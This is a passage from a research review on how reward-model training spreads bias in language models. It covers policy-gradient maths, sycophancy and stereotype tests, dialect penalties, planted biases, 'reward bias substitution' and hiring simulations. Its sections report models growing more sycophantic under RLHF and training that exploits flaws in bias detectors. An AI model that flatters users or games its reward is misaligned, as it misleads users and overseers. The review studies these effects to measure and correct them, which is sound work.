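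Consider a model with two possible outputs, a biased one with probability p and reward r₁, and an unbiased one with probability 1 − p and reward r₀. Training adjusts the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. In the standard method, called policy gradient, the model produces an output and the update depends on which one it was:

- With probability p the output is biased, and the log-odds rise in proportion to (1 − p) × r₁.
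- With probability 1 − p it is unbiased, and the log-odds fall in proportion to p × r₀.

The average step in log-odds is therefore proportional to p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀). If the biased output is rare, the model seldom produces it, so the reward has few chances to strengthen it. A small step in log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times the size of the step. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the probability of the biased output therefore grows at a speed proportional to the square of p(1 − p). With the same reward advantage, it grows about 640 times faster at 50 per cent than at 1 per cent.

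Suppose that training takes 1,000 steps to raise a pattern from 1 to 50 per cent of outputs. If the reward advantage is constant and there is no penalty, the course of training looks like this:

| Training step | Rate of the pattern |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 250 | 1.4% |
| 475 | 2% |
| 770 | 5% |
| 877 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,123 | 90% |

A tester who samples 500 outputs at step 0 and another 500 at step 250 should expect about five with the pattern in the first sample and seven in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the reward advantage that later raises the pattern's frequency to 90 per cent is already present at step 0, and a tester could find it by comparing the rewards of outputs with and without the pattern.

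The penalty slows the growth until the rate settles at the value given by the reweighting formula. That value also changes in proportion to p(1 − p). If a developer raises β in small steps and lets training finish after each one, each step raises the rate in the two-output case by p(1 − p) × the reward advantage × the increase in β.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) noted that policy gradient is very slow to raise the probability of an unlikely action, and proposed a method whose updates are not scaled by the action's current probability. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) compared learning from rewards with learning from labelled examples. If u is the probability of the right action, the speed of learning contains the factor u(1 − u) with rewards and only 1 − u with labels. A supervised model therefore learns a biased answer labelled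 as correct fastest while it still rarely gives that answer, whereas a model that learns from rewards has to produce the answer by chance before it can learn it.

Many recent language models are trained with a variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt and divides their rewards by the spread within the group. If the reward depends only on the pattern, this division lowers the exponent on p(1 − p) from 2 to 1.5, which shortens the slow phase but does not remove it.

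GRPO can also enlarge a bias that the reward does not favour. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers are correct and call a nurse "she", 30 per cent are correct and say "he", and 10 per cent are wrong. If all correct answers earn the same reward, the reweighting formula keeps "she" and "he" at two to one. But in the mathematical analysis by Rad and colleagues, which leaves out the penalty, the correct answer that was most common at the start eventually takes all the probability, because it turns up more often and so receives more of the reinforcement. A penalty would work against this, and it is uncertain how much of the effect remains in ordinary training.

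ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" is a harmless example of a reward advantage that developers noticed late. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched, but the level did not look especially alarming. A larger increase came with GPT-5.4, and the company traced it to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, that reward was higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it showed the same pattern. The growth is not a single learning curve, because it spans several models and OpenAI also reused model-written answers as training examples.

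### Where the formula stops or reverses

Reweighting cannot create an output that the starting model could never produce, because multiplying a probability of zero by any weight leaves it at zero. But as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero. The practical limit is whether an output ever appears among the sampled answers. An output with probability s appears at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing the output among 64 answers is 0.6 per cent.

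Wu and colleagues measured how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model can already do. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, it raised the success rate on the first attempt from 12 to 96 per cent, but the starting model could already solve all of them when given 2,048 attempts. Across a wide set of reasoning tests, one trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model had not solved within the allowed attempts, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Training mostly made the models succeed more often on problems they could already solve, and it appeared to add a few new ones.

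The same should be true of unwanted behaviour. An auditor who reads 500 answers from the starting model will probably not see a pattern that occurs once in 10,000. Under the formula, a reward advantage of 0.5 with β = 20 would raise the pattern's frequency to 69 per cent. The pattern would first have to appear in an answer sampled during training, but a training run usually samples far more answers than an auditor reads.

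The direction of change can also reverse as β grows, because the exponential weight gives increasing importance to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which every biased output earns 1, while unbiased outputs usually earn 0 and occasionally earn much more. If 1 per cent of the unbiased outputs earn 3 and the starting rate of bias is again 10 per cent, the biased outputs have the higher average reward, and their rate rises to 20 per cent at β = 1. The rate is only 14 per cent at β = 2 and below 3 per cent at β = 3, because the few unbiased outputs that earn 3 then carry most of the weight.

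A more worrying case can arise when biased outputs score worse on average but a few of them score very high. Gentle training then makes biased outputs less common, but strong training makes those few high-scoring outputs dominate. A developer who compares only average rewards would miss this.

### Tests on sycophancy and stereotypes

Shapira and colleagues first checked how often public reward models give sycophantic answers higher scores. They took questions with known answers and either added a user's mistaken belief, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or asked whether the language model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all the answers with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

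They then split the prompts by the sign of this difference and applied best-of-N sampling to another model. Sycophancy increased with N on the prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theorem predicts. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. The direction of the effect is well supported by these results, but the figure of 30 to 40 per cent is less certain because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions and may have differed in tone or length. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

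The closest direct evidence for discriminatory output comes from image generators. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which a generator makes a picture, to raise the picture's score from a reward model. The prompts, such as one for a photo of a doctor at a hospital, did not mention race. With two widely used reward models, a classifier labelled more than 80 per cent of the pictures that had shown Black people as showing white people after optimisation. The generators themselves did not change, so the experiment shows what these reward models favour, but not how much training on their scores would shift a model.

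Studies of language models at successive training stages disagree about how much reinforcement learning increases bias. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, on stereotyped sentences. The model's score barely changed, from 0.591 after supervised training to 0.599 after preference training and 0.594 after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined which gender a later model, OLMo 3, gave to workers when the prompt did not state one. The odds that it made a worker a woman were 2.31 times those of the base model after supervised training, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning, so most of the shift came before reinforcement learning. Stereotypes about which jobs women do persisted. By contrast,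 *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that GRPO-style training for reasoning increased stereotyping more than the other methods it compared.

All of these results are consistent with the covariance theorem, because a reward for correct mathematics may be almost uncorrelated with stereotypes in one model and somewhat correlated with them in another. None of the three studies measured that correlation, so they cannot show whether the theorem explains the differences.

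### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows which outputs show an unwanted behaviour, the theorem also supplies a remedy. Shapira and colleagues subtract a fixed amount λ from the reward of every such output, where

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. The correction returns the behaviour to its starting rate. Of all the models that do not exceed that rate, the result is the one closest, in KL divergence, to what uncorrected training would have produced. In the 10 per cent example, λ is 0.5 at every β, which exactly cancels the advantage. When rewards vary within each group, λ changes with β, and the developer has to recalculate it for a different training strength.

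The correction lowers the average reward, by 0.38 in the example at β = 8. If biased answers scored higher because they were also more useful, users lose some of that usefulness. The correction also only prevents the bias from growing, so the original 10 per cent remains.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt takes too much computation at scale and may not work for new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also propose a single penalty for all relevant prompts, which holds the average rate steady. But opposite changes can cancel out in an average, so a hiring model could become more biased against older applicants and less biased against women without changing its overall rate.

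The hardest requirement is a detector that reliably flags the behaviour during training. Any detector makes mistakes, and training against it rewards outputs that exploit them. Sycophancy is already difficult to detect because a model can endorse a belief through selective framing. Detecting discrimination would often also require comparing many outputs across groups.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction in training. They cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. It is still unknown whether their smaller adjustment preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder penalty.

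## How bias gets into rewards learned from human judgements

When training optimises a reward strongly, a biased answer needs only a small reward advantage to become common. In RLHF that advantage comes from the reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model may favour biased answers because those people share a bias, because it inherited one from the language model it is built on, or because the biased answers in the pairs happened to be better in other ways.

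### From choices to scores

A rater, often a paid contractor, reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Developers usually turn these marks into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking items by paired comparisons. It gives each answer y a hidden score r(y) and sets the chance that y₁ beats y₂ at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]

The exponential function makes both scores positive, and each answer's chance of winning is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of the two. The odds that y₁ wins are therefore exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of these odds, so adding the same number to both scores does not change the odds.

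The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and computes r. Training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). Each pair pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, more strongly when the model gave the rater's choice a low probability. Because the network computes scores from the text, any feature that tends to separate chosen answers from rejected ones also affects its scores for answers that no rater has seen.

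The formula shows how slight a bias in the choices needs to be. The last column of this table applies the reweighting formula to a pattern that starts at 10 per cent of outputs, with β = 8:

| How often raters choose the biased answer | Its reward advantage | Its rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 20% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 35% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 86% |

A rater who chooses one kind of answer 55 times in 100 would not seem prejudiced, but training at this strength makes that kind of answer more than three times as common.

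A rater's choice also doesn't show why they preferred an answer. Suppose a reward model adds a points for an accurate answer and b points for one that calls an engineer "he", and that in every pair only the accurate answer says "he". If raters choose that answer 73 per cent of the time, then a + b = 1. Raters who care only about accuracy (a = 1, b = 0) would produce the same data as raters who care only about the pronoun (a = 0, b = 1). More pairs of this kind would not distinguish between them, so the developer needs pairs in which the accurate answer says "she".

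### Biases that raters share

Random errors by raters largely cancel out, but shared biases do not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain the difference in Bradley-Terry terms. If raters compare two equally good answers 10,000 times, and some lean one way while others lean equally far the other way, each answer will win about 50 per cent of the time. If every rater instead chooses the biased answer with a probability of 55 per cent, it will win about 55 per cent of the time, and further comparisons will only measure the shared bias more precisely. Checking whether raters agree does not reveal a shared bias, and it may flag the one rater who lacks it.

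Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful working conditions shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. They have a plan for testing this but no data yet. The influence of raters' backgrounds has more support. They cite research in which raters' beliefs and identities affected which texts they labelled toxic, and other research in which language datasets and models matched the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people better than those of others.

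Researchers rarely know who rated the answers behind a public reward model, but they can test the finished model. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score every possible reply to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores to percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How well a model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. But the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.3 for ethnic groups. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompting the models to take a particular group's perspective did not remove these differences.

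This agreement suggests a common cause. It could be the raters, but the models may also have learned similar opinions from similar pretraining text.

### Lower accuracy on African American Language

Raters and their employers also influence rewards by what they leave out of the data. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, also called African American English, which triggers prejudice in language models. They started with 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and a reward model is correct if it scores the better one higher. They then used software to translate the prompts and answers into the dialect, following grammar and spelling rules that its speakers had checked.

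All 17 reward models were less accurate on the texts translated into African American Language, by 1 to 7 percentage points and 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, the prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model scored a refusal above an answer that disclosed the PIN when the texts were in mainstream English, but scored the disclosure higher when they were in African American Language. Mire and colleagues found little of the dialect in the datasets used to train reward models, which may explain part of the drop.

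The models also tended to score a translated answer lower than the original. When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English. Training on such rewards would teach a chatbot to answer speakers of African American Language in mainstream English. Some of them may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language preferred a chatbot that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because it means worse service for the same question.

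Some of the penalty may be for awkward translation. Reviewers gave the spelling software 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts translated by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, so they are a poor match for what reward models normally score. The evidence that the models are less accurate on the dialect is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally score it lower.

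### Stereotypes that cancel in the average

A reward model can look neutral overall because it has opposite biases about different groups. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models and models trained directly on preferences, and examined five in depth. One of their tests, StereoSet, gives a short context followed by two sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The table shows how often a widely downloaded reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stereotype the higher score. The percentages are converted from the paper's log-odds.

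| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

An auditor who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the model was neutral. The figure for religion is uncertain because it is based on few pairs. The wider results are similar for gender and jobs. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured the opposite in either category. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured its opposite.

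Developers often choose a reward model by its RewardBench score. Across 24 models, that score had a correlation of 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes and 0.52 with avoiding religious ones, but −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes. The negative correlation narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute it to a mixture of two kinds of model. Eleven of the 24 were language models trained directly on preferences, which were close to neutral on gender. Among the other 13, which were dedicated reward models, the correlation was 0.18 and indistinguishable from zero. These results do not show that better reward models are more sexist, but a high score is no assurance that a model avoids gender stereotypes.

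Two tests for the same bias can also disagree. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" in sentences about various occupations, yet it scored the gender stereotype higher in 67 per cent of StereoSet pairs, the highest share among the five models. Results also depend on the prompt's wording. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence cut Skywork's preference for male pronouns by more than half. A single bias score for a reward model is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat men and women in another task.

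### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

The positive correlations for race and religion mostly reflected differences between families of models, and they disappeared within a family. This suggests that the differences come from the underlying language models, since developers normally build a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about "agency", such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about "communion", such as "love" and "family". On average,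 the ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based ones. The original language models showed the same difference before being trained to give rewards.

To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. Removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons or more, which still did not close the gap between either model and Alibaba's Qwen. Two published models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

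The base model can influence RLHF in two ways. Its tendencies determine the starting probabilities, P₀(y), and if the reward model comes from the same family, similar tendencies also affect the reward, r(y). A penalty for moving away from the starting model corrects neither effect.

Christian and colleagues did not test how the models treat protected groups, but their word categories are still relevant to discrimination. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) cites research in which language models writing reference letters described women as "warm" or "supportive" and men as "leaders" or "innovators". A reward model that favours one set of words might also affect which candidates sound suitable for a job, though this is untested speculation.

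### When the biased answers are also the better ones

Unbiased raters can still produce a biased reward model. Hahm and colleagues demonstrated this by planting a harmless bias in a language model. The model's answers that used the word "AI" were better than its other answers. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used the best and worst answers to each prompt as a preference pair.

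When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time. But in 41.2 per cent of the preference pairs, the chosen answer contained the word and the rejected answer did not, while the reverse was true in 0.12 per cent. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36.1 and 1.3 per cent. The reward model trained on the preference pairs learned to favour the word, giving the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9 per cent of new pairs with similar content.

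The share of the language model's answers that contained the word rose from 19.4 per cent before reinforcement learning to 100 per cent afterwards. It also reached 100 per cent with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Meanwhile the answers improved, so a developer who tracked only quality would have judged the training successful.

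Hahm and colleagues repeated the test with nine other planted biases, including populist propaganda, promotion of brands such as Nike and claims that one sex is superior. All nine became more frequent when a reward model picked the best of several answers. They did not run full reinforcement learning on these biases, so they observed the rise to 100 per cent only for the keyword.

The bias grew only when the word "AI" was linked to answer quality. With that link, even four outside reward models that penalized the word made it more common, because they rewarded the better answers. This fits the covariance theorem.

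A biased reward model can also pass its bias to the language models it is used to train. Hahm and colleagues used one to train two ordinary language models whose answers had no link between the keyword and quality. The keyword's rate rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other. In another test, biased pairs caused amplification when they made up only 5 per cent of the preference data.

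It is not known whether such links arise naturally, and Hahm and colleagues leave the question to future work. One could arise if pretraining text contained more detailed accounts of male engineers than of female ones, which might make a model's answers about men more informative. Nobody has yet measured how often stereotyped answers from ordinary models are also better answers.

### How much reinforcement adds to bias in hiring

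Biased reward models matter only if training on their scores changes what language models do. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten language models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Each test gave the model a vacancy and two applicants and asked which one to interview. The study varied one applicant's name to suggest race and sex, and the graduation date to suggest an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. It collected 121,600 decisions from each version of each model, using repeated trials across 76 occupations.

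Post-training lowered an older applicant's chance of getting an interview by 3.6 percentage points relative to a younger applicant's. The change went against older applicants in eight of the ten models. In IBM's Granite 4, the gap grew from zero to 10 points. An applicant with one similar rival has about a 50% chance of selection, so a 10-point gap is substantial.

The post-trained models also agreed with one another much more. Bone and colleagues found that the share of applicants who would be rejected more often than not by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Most of this increase occurred because the models had become better at matching qualifications to vacancies, as employers want, and so tended to reject the same weak applicants. But older applicants were more likely to fall into this group: 20.1 per cent did, compared with 14.5 per cent of younger ones.

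It would be easy to blame reinforcement learning for the age gap. Post-training has several stages, however, and for one model, Olmo, the developer has published a version from each. Bone and colleagues tested all four:

| Version of Olmo | Effect of being older on the chance of an interview |
|---|---|
| Base model | −5.1 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −10.1 points |
| After preference training (DPO) | −9.4 points |
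| After reinforcement learning | −9.3 points |

The whole increase came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The later stages narrowed the gap only slightly, perhaps by chance. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* likewise found that most of the shift in how OLMo 3 assigns gender to workers came before reinforcement learning.

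These results are evidence against reinforcement being the main source of bias in chatbots, but they do not rule out RLHF as a source. Olmo is a single model. Its preference stage used DPO, and its final stage based rewards on things a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. It never learned from the scores of a reward model like those that Mire and colleagues or Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested. A similar set of published versions from a model trained with ordinary RLHF would be much better evidence.

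Later training can also reduce bias. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 was 7.1 points less likely to select an applicant with a typically Black name, and Granite 4 was 6.5 points less likely. Afterwards, the gaps were −0.2 and +1.0 points. Bone and colleagues could not tell which stage of training reduced them. In Olmo, the share of variation in decisions explained by race, sex and age together rose by 1.2 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, then fell by 0.9 points after preference training. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found near-neutral scores on gender stereotypes in DPO-trained models, which also suggests that later training can reduce bias. The effect of preference training appears to depend on the type of bias and the data, and it can make a model fairer by race while leaving it unfair by age.

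### Repairs and their limits

Collecting preferences for fair answers is one way to try to correct this bias, but it worked poorly in one experiment. Mahesh tried to teach a small Llama model to describe workers in a balanced way, with at least one agency word and one communion word in each sentence. After supervised fine-tuning on 750 balanced examples, 99.9 per cent of its sentences met the rule. After DPO on 750 pairs of balanced and unbalanced sentences, only about 4.5 per cent did. Mahesh argues that a ranking shows which sentence is better but doesn't specify what every sentence must contain. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison favoured supervised training, because the examples came from 18 templates that the model could imitate and the DPO run used a learning rate only a quarter as high.

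Penalising stereotypes can also make a reward model worse at judging relevance. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez paired a stereotyped but relevant sentence with an irrelevant one, four of their five main models scored the relevant sentence higher in 87 to 95 per cent of pairs. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, was the best at avoiding stereotypes overall, but it scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56 per cent of pairs. Explicitly instructing it to continue the text largely removed this fault, but also removed its overall tendency to avoid stereotypes.

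Other repairs target accidental patterns in general. Hahm and colleagues tried three kinds of reward model designed to resist them. With one, the keyword still rose to 100 per cent of answers. With the other two, it reached only 59 and 67 per cent, but answer quality improved much less. Repeatedly collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model reduced the amplification by the fifth round, again with slower gains in quality. General-purpose methods have trouble removing bias while keeping quality when the two are closely linked in the data.

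A developer who knows which bias to remove can sometimes do it inside the reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, represent each answer by the list of numbers, h, from which the reward model computes its score. They average h over examples that have a feature, such as a long answer, and over examples that lack it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. Replacing h with

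h − (p · h)p

removes the part of h that lies along p. This reduced biases related to length, to expressions of uncertainty and to the order of answers, without a significant loss of accuracy on a general test. Sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular models resisted this treatment. Fein and colleagues expected fairness to belong with these harder cases, because it depends on context, but they did not test it.

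Some earlier attempts to correct bias in reward models went too far. Older models tended to favour long answers, so developers trained newer ones on data chosen to remove that preference. Several of the newer models penalise length instead. In tests with school mathematics problems, they were less likely to score a correct answer above a wrong one if the correct answer was wordy.

A repair that removes one bias can strengthen another, an effect that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call "reward bias substitution" in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for length. As intended, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the length penalty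 caused neither change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage.

A hypothetical example shows how the same thing could happen with discrimination. Suppose that a hiring assistant justifies its choice with the phrase "digital native" in 10 per cent of its answers and "recent graduate" in another 10 per cent. Both phrases favour young applicants, and both earn 0.5 more reward than a neutral reason. The developer notices the first phrase and subtracts 0.5 from every answer that uses it. With β = 8, the reweighting formula gives:

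| Reason given | Before training | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital native" | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| "Recent graduate" | 10% | 47% | 86% |
| Neutral | 80% | 7% | 13% |

After the repair, 87 per cent of the answers still favour the young, compared with 93 per cent without it, even though a search for "digital native" would suggest that the repair had worked. No experiment has yet shown this kind of swap between two discriminatory cues, but the formula requires only that both cues earn extra reward and that the developer penalises one.

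Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out substitution. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting language model. The test answers, the rewards before and after correction, and the true quality of every answer are the same. Any score computed on the test set is therefore the same in all four cases, yet training produces a clean repair in one and, in the others, a repair with a new bias, a swap of one bias for another, or a loss of quality. The scores cannot distinguish these outcomes because training moves the language model towards answers that the test set may hardly contain.

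The remedy is to test the answers that optimisation produces. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different starting models briefly, or to pick the best of several answers from each. Developers should then measure quality and other likely biases as well as the bias they meant to remove. The researchers reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to confirm success by this standard. The method also detects only the biases that the developer chooses to measure. Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A hiring assistant could pass all three checks and still prefer the recent graduate, so its developer would also need to compare selection rates by age, sex and race.

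## How systems that choose their own data create group differences

Two groups apply for the same kind of job every year, and 90 per cent of each group would do it well. The employer has no past hiring records and no prejudice, and its hiring system gets an accurate reward of 1 if a new employee does well and 0 otherwise. The system hires one person from each group, then always hires from the group with the higher average reward so far.

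In 18 per cent of runs, those first two hires are enough to exclude a group for good. The chance that one group's first hire succeeds while the other's fails is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. The group with the failure then has an average of 0. The other group's average may fall later, but its first success keeps it above 0, so the system never returns to the group with the failure. Which group is excluded depends entirely on chance. In the remaining runs, the groups start with the same average, but later failures can separate them and lead to more exclusions.

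A longer trial period does not help. If the system first hires five people from each group, there is a 54 per cent chance that the groups' success rates in the trial will differ. Suppose one group has five successes and the other has four. The system will hire from the second group again only if the first group's average drops to 80 per cent or below, which is unlikely when its true rate is 90 per cent.

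The employer has no reason to notice the exclusion, because its hires succeed 90 per cent of the time with or without the excluded group. The reward is already as high as it can be. Every entry in the employer's records is true, but the records are incomplete. Old files can also be incomplete, because they lack outcomes for people whom recruiters rejected, but here the system started with no files and created the gap itself. If a hundred employers each train their own system, chance will spread the exclusions over both groups, but if they all buy the same trained system, they will all exclude the same group.

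### Stereotypes from efficient learning

Always choosing the better average is a crude strategy, so a better algorithm might seem to be the answer. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, found the same side effect in Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems with mathematical guarantees of good performance. It works like this:

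1. For each group, the learner keeps a probability distribution over possible success rates. At the start all rates are equally likely, so the expected rate is 50 per cent.
2. In each round, the learner draws one random value from each group's distribution and chooses the group with the highest value.
3. It updates the chosen group's distribution. After s successes and f failures, the expected rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

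A group's first success raises the learner's estimate of the group's success rate from 50 to 67 per cent, and a second raises it to 75. Each success makes the learner more likely to choose that group again, while its estimates for the other groups do not change.

Bai and colleagues simulated 50 games of 40 rounds with four groups, each of which succeeded 90 per cent of the time. The learner concentrated on one group, rated it above the others, and was mostly wrong about the groups it seldom chose. The formula gives an expected rate of 88 per cent for 27 successes in 30 attempts, which is close to the truth, but only 50 per cent for one success in two attempts. A learner that picked groups at random had equal contact with all of them and judged them more accurately.

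When the groups really differed, with success rates of 10, 30, 50 and 90 per cent, Thompson sampling found the best group and estimated most of the rates accurately. Equal groups with high success rates are harder, because a learner that succeeds nine times in ten with one group tends to keep choosing it.

In two online experiments, 2,404 adults played a similar game set in a fictional city with four invented groups. In each of 40 rounds, they chose a new person to help them run a small business, and earned a point worth one cent if that person was helpful. Afterwards they estimated how often each group would help and rated its warmth and competence. Like the simulated learner, people formed different impressions of groups that did not differ. Because the groups were invented and the players belonged to none of them, neither existing prejudice nor loyalty to their own group explains the result.

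### Language models in a hiring game

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns Toma City into a hiring game for language models. The model acts as a consultant to the mayor and fills 40 vacancies. The 20 jobs fall into four categories based on how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Lawyers and bankers are in one category, for example, and janitors and cashiers in another. One new applicant from each group applies for every vacancy, and the model is told only each applicant's group. It recommends a group and is then told whether the person was a good fit. It isn't told that every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job.

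A model that favoured one group for legal work and another for cleaning would be sorting people by origin. To measure this, Wu and colleagues use a stratification index:

SI = average over games of [2 − average over groups of H(p)]

Here p lists the share of a group's hires in each of the four job categories, and H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ is the entropy of those shares. Entropy is 2 if a group's jobs are spread evenly over the four categories and 0 if they are all in one. The index therefore runs from 0, for no sorting, to 2, for complete segregation. When vacancies divide equally among the categories, the index also equals the information, in bits, that a person's group gives about their job.

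Random choice scored 0.25, because 40 hires rarely divide evenly. People scored 0.84, and the leading language models of the time averaged 1.39. The index would be 0.84 if each group got 76 per cent of its jobs in one category, with the rest spread evenly, and 1.39 if that share were about 90 per cent.

Two checks suggest that the models probably did not start with these preferences, for example because "Tufa" sounds like a lawyer's name. First, the researchers gave the models single vacancies with no history, 20 times for each job. The combined index was between 0.03 and 0.23, depending on the model and prompt, far below the scores in the full game. These figures are also below the random score of 0.25, but that comparison is too generous because chance alone produces a lower index over 400 choices than over 40. Second, the group that ended up with a given kind of work changed from one game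 to the next, whereas a fixed prejudice would have favoured the same group each time.

When the groups had real names (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and the jobs were ones that people stereotypically associate with them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted just as strongly, with indices from 1.21 to 1.52. But the allocations varied much less from game to game, which suggests that the models were mostly reproducing existing stereotypes. An auditor can therefore run a system repeatedly and check whether it always disadvantages the same group. If it does, the cause is probably its training or its reward; if the group changes, early luck is more likely.

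The effect was similarly strong outside this game, when models assigned refugees to Canadian cities or conscripts to branches of an army, and the models earned no points in the army version. It also persisted when models alternated between reasoning and using a tool, a common set-up for AI agents. GPT-4o scored 1.11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.42 in that set-up.

Newer and larger models sorted people more than older and smaller ones did. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models attend more closely to past results and so follow early successes more consistently. Yet the newer and larger models do better on BBQ, a standard benchmark for social bias. BBQ uses separate questions, so it can't reveal a preference that a model forms over 40 decisions. A company that relied on it to choose a hiring assistant could end up with one that sorts people more.

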